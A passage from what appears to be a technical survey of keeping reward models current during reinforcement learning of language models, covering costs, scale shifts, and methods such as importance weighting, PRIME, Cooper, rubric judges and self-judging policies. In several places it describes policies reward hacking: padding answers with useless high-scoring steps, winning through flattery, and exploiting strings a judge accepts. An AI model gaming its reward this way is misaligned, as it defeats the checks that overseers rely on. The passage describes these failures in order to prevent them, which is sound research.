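| Labelling by people | $20,000 to $660,000 |
| Fitting | $300 |
| Measuring on-policy accuracy | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Trial run of 400 steps | $7,800 |
| Swapping in the new version | Mostly engineering time |

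DeepSeek's phrase "substantial computational resources" is therefore hard to justify for a single fit. It makes more sense if it covers many rounds on very long answers, or the trial runs needed to trust each new version. Failed attempts also add to the total. The RLHF Book notes that as of 2026 a single experiment on how to scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a team that tries several retraining schedules at that scale could easily use more than the 147,000 hours in DeepSeek's table.

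### A second large model in the pipeline

DeepSeek's other complaint was that retraining complicates the pipeline. Memory is one reason. Although only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, a GPU cluster has to store all 660 billion. At two bytes each, they need 17 H800 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter because the cluster must also store gradients and optimizer state, and this raises the total to about 132 GPUs.

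DeepSeek's software reduces the problem by moving each model out of GPU memory when its phase of the step ends. The reward model then takes up no GPU memory while the policy trains, but the system has to load it again for the next batch. Memory can run short even with much smaller models, such as the policies and reward model that Huang, Xia and colleagues used, which had no more than 8 billion parameters each. When they measured the resources needed for a full reward model update, they turned off gradient calculations for the policy, partly to avoid running out of memory, although a real run needs gradients for both models.

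Scoring answers also takes GPU time. A reward model of R1's size would have needed about 1,700 GPU-hours, not counting attention, to score all 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's run if each were the average length of a mathematics example. That is about 13 times the GPU-hours needed to fit the model once, because the policy writes 40 times as many answers as the training set contains and scoring an answer takes a third as many operations as training on it. Scoring would take just as many GPU-hours with a reward model that was never retrained, so these hours are not part of retraining.

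The delay can be longer than one would expect from the operation count. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to operate a computer, with a learned judge providing the reward. When the judge began only after each attempt had ended, each round of interaction had 18.3 seconds of overhead beyond the agent's and the computer's own work, most of it spent waiting for verdicts. Running the judge while attempts were still in progress cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

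Swapping reward models during a run creates a further problem, because two versions can rank answers identically but score them on different scales. PPO is sensitive to this difference. If the old version gives an average answer 2 points and the new one gives it 5, PPO's value model still predicts 2 immediately after the swap, so an average answer gets an advantage of about +3. The update then reinforces average answers until the value model learns the new scale. A team can prevent this by retraining the value model or rescaling the new scores, but either adds a step to build and check.

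GRPO has no value model, and it cancels any shift or change of scale in the learned score if one version of the reward model scores the whole group. A change of scale no longer cancels when the learned score is only part of the reward. R1's total reward includes the share of words in the intended language, to keep the model from mixing English and Chinese. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 0.2 higher than answer B, but B's share of words in the intended language is 30 percentage points higher. B then leads by 0.1 in total. If a new version of the reward model doubles its gap between the answers to 0.4, A leads by 0.1 instead. The update now favours the answer that mixes languages more, even though the reward model still ranks the two answers the same way.

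Changes in reward scale also make a run harder to monitor. If the mean reward falls from 0.7 to 0.6 after a swap, the policy may have become worse, or the new version may have stopped rewarding an exploit. To tell which, the team has to score a fixed set of answers with both versions. To reproduce the run, the team must also keep every version of the reward model, the labels used to train it, and a record of the step at which it was introduced. Small differences between two runs can grow, because a slightly different policy produces different answers, and retraining on those answers produces a different reward model.

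### Retraining schedules at laboratories

Early on, the laboratories that retrained reward models did so between rounds of policy training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported updating their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Lambert cites early versions of Claude and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as models that benefited from several stages of such training. Llama 2's data collection had 14 stages and, according to *The Economics of Alignment*, yielded about a million preference pairs. That many pairs would cost $300,000 to $670,000 at the post's own prices and more at those in the unofficial notes.

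This schedule suits human labelling because engineers can test the last reward model and prepare the next run while people compare answers from one version of the policy. "On-policy" has a looser meaning here than inside a training step. According to Lambert, teams count preference data as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, even if later updates have changed the policy.

By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* describes no retraining during R1's final run, only the 400-step limit on preference-based rewards. Another round would have been affordable, because AI supplied the labels and training a reward model took a few dozen GPU-hours, but stopping early was simpler.

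Less is known about current schedules at the leading companies. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Longer runs may make mid-run retraining more practical. The RLHF Book reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model released in November 2025, took four weeks on 200 GPUs. That is long enough for several weekly batches of human labels, whereas R1's run would have ended before the first batch.

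### What checkers cost

Checkers also cost money, starting with the answers or tests they compare outputs against. DeepSeek took many of its problems from exams and competitions, for which others had already written the answers or tests. It had to generate the missing tests for 7,655 competition programming problems itself, and it did not publish what that cost.

The price of human-written answers gives a rough guide to the cost of new problems. According to the unofficial notes, a human-written completion cost $5 to $50 in 2022. At that rate, reference answers for 26,000 mathematics questions, the number DeepSeek used, would cost $130,000 to $1.3 million. Expert problems at the limit of what current models can solve could cost more, and a team also has to check the answers for errors.

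Rule-based rewards need maintenance too. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs on one or a few GPUs, all with rewards computed by programs. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A search agent went through five versions while Verma debugged a reward that gives credit for other behaviour only when the answer is correct. Rule-based rewards are usually easier to fix than learned ones, however, because a programmer can read the rule, correct it and rerun it on stored answers without collecting new labels.

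Running a check can also take more computation than any other part of training. Matching a number takes almost no time, but an agent that proposes machine-learning methods gets a verifiable score only after someone trains and tests each proposal. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) saves computation by replacing those experiments with a trained critic. With the critic as the only source of reward, the policy generally improved over as many as 160 training steps on two tasks, designing clustering algorithms and generating graphs. The researchers chose to run the critic 16 times per judgement to balance the reliability of the reward against the computation needed. In other cases a learned reward can add to training time, which rose by a quarter when Huang, Zeng and colleagues added a small judge to a mathematics checker.

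The costs also fall at different times. A team can reuse a correct reference answer in every later run, because it stays correct however much the policy changes, but a set of comparisons becomes less useful as the policy moves away from the answers in it. Suppose reference answers for 26,000 questions cost $20 each, or $520,000 in total, and each round of 66,000 human comparisons costs $66,000, at $1 per pair. The total spent on comparisons would pass the cost of the reference answers in the eighth round. With AI labels at $2,640 per round, that would take nearly 200 rounds, so a learned reward can be much cheaper than a new set of reference answers if only labelling costs are counted.

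## Ways to update a learned reward during training

Training already generates new answers from the policy, so the main difficulty in updating a reward model is finding out which of them are good. Fitting the model takes little effort by comparison. Methods for keeping a reward model up to date therefore differ mainly in whether they get information about quality from the old labels, a checker, or a large language model's knowledge.

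### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the original comparisons and change how much each one counts. They use importance weighting, a statistical technique that estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each pair of answers gets the weight

w = [π_i(chosen) / π_1(chosen)] · [π_i(rejected) / π_1(rejected)]

where π_1 is the starting policy, which wrote the pair, and π_i is the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5. The average weighted loss on the old pairs then equals, in expectation, the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. With enough data, the fit approaches the parameters that suit the current policy, which more labels of the old kind could not achieve on their own.

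Reweighting the comparisons can help in the earlier example of confident answers. Half of the starting policy's answers sounded confident, and all of the trained policy's answers do. Confident answers are now twice as likely, so a pair of them gets a weight of 4 (2 × 2), and every other pair gets 0. Both answers in each remaining pair sound confident, so the reward model has to learn some other sign of quality, but it has only a quarter of the comparisons to learn from.

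This loss of data appears in the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove. With N comparisons, the reweighted model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R_N measures how easily this class of reward models can fit random noise in N comparisons. W multiplies both terms because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the fit, along with any accidents in their labels. The second term shrinks only with the square root of N, so a tenfold increase in W requires 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

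For text, the weights can be enormous. If the current policy gives every token in a pair of 50-token summaries 10% more probability than before, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compress the weights in all their language-model experiments:

w′ = [w / (0.9 + 0.1w)]^0.001

The fraction can't exceed 10, and 10^0.001 is about 1.002, so no pair gains more than about 0.2% in weight. Pairs can lose more weight than that. If the current policy gives each of the 100 tokens an eighth of its former probability, w′ is 0.81. The reward model still learns from nearly all the old data but gives slightly less weight to answers that the policy has stopped writing.

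To limit retraining, the method divides training into stages. Each stage trains the reward model on the reweighted comparisons, then trains the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled answers. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of the stage, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. Each stage also starts with a new value model for PPO. Shorter stages gave worse results, perhaps because a new value model predicts poorly over its first 20,000 or so answers.

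Ackermann and colleagues used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled the training pairs and also judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers:

| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
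| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others shows a single run. The gains are large in summarization and small in chat. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate in summarization rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the improvement does not depend on a particular gold model. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

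Much of this gain came from letting the policy move further, not from a better reward model. In a separate set of single runs with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7% after three stages, so moving the reference accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. No run retrained the reward model with equal weights, so it is unclear whether weights this close to 1 contributed anything. The small artificial task with actions on a square, where Ackermann and colleagues used the weights uncompressed, gives better evidence for the weighting. Ordinary PPO stalled on that task, while three stages of the full method came close to the best possible policy.

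The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every answer in the comparisons. A team that collected the answers from its own model can calculate these, but public preference data often comes from models whose probabilities are unavailable.

### Adding unlabelled answers

Other methods train the reward model on the policy's new answers without human labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then sample ten answers per instruction from the trained policy. They retrain the reward model with these answers and use it to train a new policy from the original starting point.

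One version of their method generates its own labels. A separate language model groups the ten answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If the largest group contains enough of the ten, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the policy's most frequent answer is its best, which is often reasonable for a factual question. But if seven of the ten answers share a mistake, the new label teaches the reward model to prefer that mistake.

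The other version adds no labels. It trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two answers to the same instruction have in common and discard the rest, which should remove superficial features. This could also remove differences in quality, which the reward model needs to rank the answers, so the method relies on the human comparisons still in the training data to preserve them.

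Lang and colleagues tested both versions on LLaMA-7B, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the opponent, on 805 instructions. With simulated judges, the win rate was 46.8% for ordinary PPO, 49.1% for the version without labels and 50.2% for the version with generated labels. With human judges, the win rates were 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%. A win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gains are modest. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the version with generated labels. In summarization with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between runs. It beat PPO in chat with Pythia 1B but did worse than PPO in both tasks with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

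*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* introduces a method called DIAL, which tries to make old and new answers look alike to the reward model. The reward model gets a second output, the critic, which learns to score old answers differently from new ones. The size of the difference estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of change needed to turn one distribution into the other. The reward model's internal representation then changes to reduce this distance, while the reward output continues to learn from the labelled old pairs. A theorem in the paper gives the aim:

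error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K/2) · distance

where K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change from one answer to another.

The paper acknowledges that the reward model can align the two sets of answers through a shortcut and still learn the wrong rule. For example, it could match confident, correct old answers with confident, wrong new ones. The distance between the two sets would then be small, but the reward model would confidently prefer the wrong answers.

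Most of the DIAL experiments concern transfer between fixed datasets, such as from English to Korean. The only test during reinforcement learning used a 2-billion-parameter policy and 227 questions that may sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The policy was supposed to answer some and refuse others. After every pass through the questions, the reward model adapted to one new answer per question. Across three runs, true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out questions. This is direct evidence that adaptation can help, but the task is narrow, and DIAL needed a falling learning rate to remain stable.

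Huang, Xia and colleagues give the reward model the policy's internal activations as an additional input. Their Real-Time Aligned Reward Model (R2M) freezes the reward model's language model and trains only its scoring layer and a small attention component, which takes the policy's last-layer activations for each answer as input. At first, the score depends only on the reward model's own representation, but the policy's activations gradually gain influence during training. R2M adjusts the trainable parts after every policy update, which is practical because they are small.

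R2M takes its training labels from the reward model's own scores, marking the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to an answer that opens with a compliment and 0.4 to a better answer without one. The answer with the compliment is then labelled as preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is 0.44, and reducing it raises that answer's score further relative to the better one's.

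Compared with plain RLOO, R2M nevertheless raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, and by 6.3% in summarization. Correcting for answer length reduced the chat gains to between 2.9% and 6.1%, so longer answers account for part of them. The activations may supply useful information, since Huang, Xia and colleagues found that in the policy's deeper layers, two answers with the same human label have more similar activations than two with different labels. The training loss also includes a term that increases the differences between scores within a group. As Razin and colleagues' theory predicts, greater reward variance can speed up RLOO even if the ranking does not improve.

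### Errors that old labels can't correct

The old comparisons can correct an error in a reward model only if they already contain evidence of the error. In the confidence example they did, because a quarter of the pairs compared two confident answers. The reward model had not used this evidence because tone was easier to learn.

In the length example, by contrast, reweighting slows the policy's movement in the wrong direction past 200 words but cannot reverse it. Suppose the starting policy's answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 25. Only about one in a billion is longer than 250 words, and a dataset of ordinary size contains no pair whose average length is above 200, so the longer answer is better in every pair. Reweighting can make a straight-line reward rise less steeply with length, but no set of positive weights can make it fall.

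Sampling 300-word answers without labelling them would show that the policy has changed, but not whether the change is good. The reward model would have to estimate that from agreement among answers, their resemblance to old ones or its own scores. Any of these estimates can be right, and a large pretrained model may have learned enough about writing to give padding low scores. But if the reward model and the policy share an error, the procedure provides no evidence against it.

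These methods therefore make better use of existing labels with few extra resources, but they can't replace occasionally collecting new ones. *D2PO* found that even a small number of new labels was useful.

### Labels from a checker

A checker can label every new answer at little cost. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), uses these labels to retrain a process reward model throughout the run. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME maintains two language models, the policy and an implicit process reward model of the kind that Yuan and colleagues proposed. One step works as follows:

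1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question.
2. The checker marks every answer right or wrong.
3. The process reward model trains on these marks, raising the total reward of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones.
4. Each token gets a reward from the log ratio between the process reward model and a reference model.
5. The policy trains on an advantage that combines the token rewards with the checker's verdict.

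PRIME compares the answers in a group as RLOO does. If the verdicts in a group of four are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the outcome part of the advantage is +0.67 for right answers and −0.67 for wrong ones. The token rewards then shift credit between parts of the same answer.

Updating the learned reward needs no additional answers or labels, because training the policy already requires both. It only adds the computation and memory needed to train a second language model at every step.

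Cui and colleagues compared this updated model with a frozen one, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and real mathematics problems. The frozen process reward model was more accurate on the policy's answers at first, because it had already been trained on a separate dataset, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate during the run and produced a better policy. *D2PO* found the same pattern on small artificial tasks.

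PRIME already has a correct verdict for every answer, so its learned reward can't extend training to tasks without a checker. Liu and colleagues note that PRIME applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The learned reward can add information about where an answer succeeded or failed. It can also provide a signal when every answer in a group fails. The outcome part of the advantage is then zero for all of them, but the token rewards still differ, based on what the process reward model has learned from other questions.

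The checker only partly limits reward hacking. If the policy finds a wrong answer with a high process reward, the next reward update lowers that answer's total. But if the policy adds useless steps with high rewards to a correct solution, the checker still marks the solution right, so the label gives no reason to lower those rewards. Gao, Chen and colleagues describe the underlying mismatch between reward training, which fits the total for a finished answer, and reinforcement learning, which uses the scores of the answer's unfinished parts.

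Summing step rewards rewards such padding, since ten useless steps worth 0.2 each add 2 to the total. The survey describes a method called PURE that addresses this by valuing each step by the lowest reward from that step onward instead of the sum. Steps with spuriously high rewards then can't raise the value of the rest of the solution.

Cooper, another method from 2025, updates a judge that compares the policy's answer with a reference. A rule-based checker makes few mistakes when it accepts an answer and many more when it rejects one. The checker in the earlier example accepts 86% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, about 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong, but 12% of the rejected answers are right. Cooper therefore uses accepted answers as positive examples and ignores the rejections. For negative examples, it has a language model rewrite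 correct answers to make them wrong.

The judge can then accept correct answers that the checker would reject because of their notation, while still training on mostly reliable labels. In the Cooper experiments, with policies of about 1 billion parameters, training against a fixed judge led to reward hacking and collapse, and updating the judge prevented both. The rewritten answers may still resemble ordinary mistakes, so if the policy discovers a meaningless string that the judge accepts, the negative examples may not include it.

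Cooper also needs a reference answer for every question, so it can reduce the errors of an existing checker but doesn't help with essays or medical advice.

### Updating the instructions of a judge

Some teams use a large language model as the judge and update its instructions instead of its parameters. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions with search tools and write answers with citations, uses rubrics that change as the policy does. The judge gives each criterion a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is

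S = Σ w_k · score_k / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights penalize faults. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the policy learns to satisfy both with an answer full of irrelevant quotations. The answer scores (1 + 1)/2, or 1. If the team adds a criterion for irrelevant quotations with a weight of −1, the same answer scores (1 + 1 − 1)/2, or 0.5, from the next step onward. The team doesn't have to refit a reward model or collect comparison data.

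The new criterion works only if a person or model has noticed the fault and the judge can recognize it. Rewriting a rubric also doesn't make a weak judge more accurate. A longer rubric gives such a judge more chances to credit half-met criteria, the most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

### The policy as its own judge

The largest models reduce the need for a separate reward model still further. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per verdict. On the first RewardBench, its average accuracy was 87.0% with a single judgement and 89.6% with a majority vote of six.

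Agnihotri and Kapoor summarize how three later models build their judges:

- **Kimi K2**, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares its own answers in pairs against a set of written criteria.
- **Kimi K3**, its successor, uses a judge that works as an agent. It writes a rubric for the task, then ranks the answers in a tournament of two-way comparisons.
- **DeepSeek-V4** has no numerical reward models. The policy itself acts as a generative reward model and grades answers with the help of rubrics.

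During Kimi K2's training, Moonshot AI keeps updating the judge on the policy's answers to tasks with verifiable rewards, so tests and reference answers correct its verdicts. The company expects some of this accuracy to carry over to subjective tasks. A judge that learns to spot a false step in a proof may also spot a false claim in an essay. But verifiable tasks give little information about tone or usefulness, so they can't correct a preference for flattery. Rubrics hold the judges of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 to stated criteria, but when the judge writes the rubric, as in Kimi K3, it also chooses the criteria.

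Pairwise ranking avoids the per-prompt offset because it compares only answers to the same prompt, but it also discards information about how good the answers are overall. If all 16 answers are poor, one still wins the tournament, and the policy learns to write more answers like it.

DeepSeek also limited how much of DeepSeek-V4's training depends on a learned reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each domain with GRPO, using prompts and rewards for that domain. The company then replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage used for earlier models with on-policy distillation, in which one model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This stage needs no reward scores, but the final model can still pick up any flaws that a specialist learned from its judge.

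When the policy is the judge, every policy update also updates the judge, so there is no separate reward model to store or to become outdated as the policy changes. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a separate judge of the same size would fill the memory of 40 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

But the judge can't correct mistakes it shares with the policy. Suppose a policy, acting as judge, accepts 95% of its true claims and 80% of its false ones, because it assigns a high probability to most of what it writes. The gap J between these two rates is 0.15. A separate judge that accepts 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones has a J of 0.85. Training can also damage the judge directly, since every update that changes how the policy writes also changes the parameters it uses for judging. A team therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy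 on the current policy's outputs, using labels from another source.

Sharing parameters does not solve calibration either. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, who built a competing judge, neither Moonshot AI nor DeepSeek reports whether its judges' scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report leaves a finer treatment of calibrated uncertainty to future work.

### The cost of written judgements

A judge that writes out its reasoning replaces the compute used for retraining with compute used on every answer. If a judge of R1's size wrote 2,000 tokens for each of the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's run, it would generate about 10.6 billion tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, this would take about 550 GPU-hours at 40% of the GPUs' peak speed. Generation usually runs far below that speed because the model produces tokens one after another. At 5% of peak, judging would take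 4,400 GPU-hours.

Refitting a reward model 25 times during the same run, at 150 GPU-hours per fit, would take about 3,750 GPU-hours. Having the judge write a single verdict per answer takes roughly as much computation, and six votes per answer would take about 26,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of the whole run. The judge may still need fewer resources overall, because retraining also requires fresh labels and tests.

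Tournaments can use more tokens. A simple knockout among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120. At 2,000 tokens per comparison, the knockout uses 30,000 tokens and comparing every pair uses 240,000. The 16 answers would total about 23,000 tokens if they were as long as the average general example in R1's supervised data.

Judging a coding agent's work can take longer than the work itself. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), three judges evaluated each run of an agent on a simple task. The agent took 25 to 41 seconds and the judges took 128 to 178 seconds, or 77% to 86% of the total time. This was an evaluation, not a training run. A team training a policy could run many judges in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. A judge that outputs a probability without writing anything, like Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model, avoids most of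 that computation, although a fixed one can still drift.

### The methods compared

| Method | Source of truth | Extra cost | Demonstrated scale (parameters) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Original comparisons | 19% more time for three stages | Policies up to 6.9 billion | Cannot correct scores for kinds of answers missing from the comparisons |
| Reward Learning on Policy | Original comparisons; in one version, also agreement among the policy's answers | Ten answers per instruction and a second training run | 7 billion | Can turn a frequent mistake into a preferred answer |
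| DIAL | Original comparisons | Adapting the reward model after every pass through the prompts | 2 billion, on 227 questions | Can match good old answers with bad new ones |
| R2M | The reward model's own scores and the policy's activations | Training a small component at every step | Up to 8 billion | Reinforces existing ranking errors |
| PRIME | Checker | Training a second language model at every step | 7 billion | Needs a checker, and outcome labels leave step scores uncertain |
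| Cooper | Answers that a checker accepts | Updating the judge and generating wrong answers | About 1 billion | Needs reference answers and may miss new exploits |
| Changing rubrics (*DR Tulu*) | Written criteria and the judge's knowledge | Judge calls and new criteria | 8 billion | Misses faults that no criterion covers |
| Kimi K2's judge | Written criteria, corrected by verifiable tasks | Pairwise judgements | 1 trillion | Verifiable tasks say little about taste or tone |
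| Kimi K3's judge | A rubric that the judge writes | A tournament for each group of answers | A company's flagship model | The judge also chooses the standard |
| DeepSeek-V4's judge | Rubrics and the policy's own knowledge | Written judgements | 1.6 trillion | Shares the policy's mistakes |
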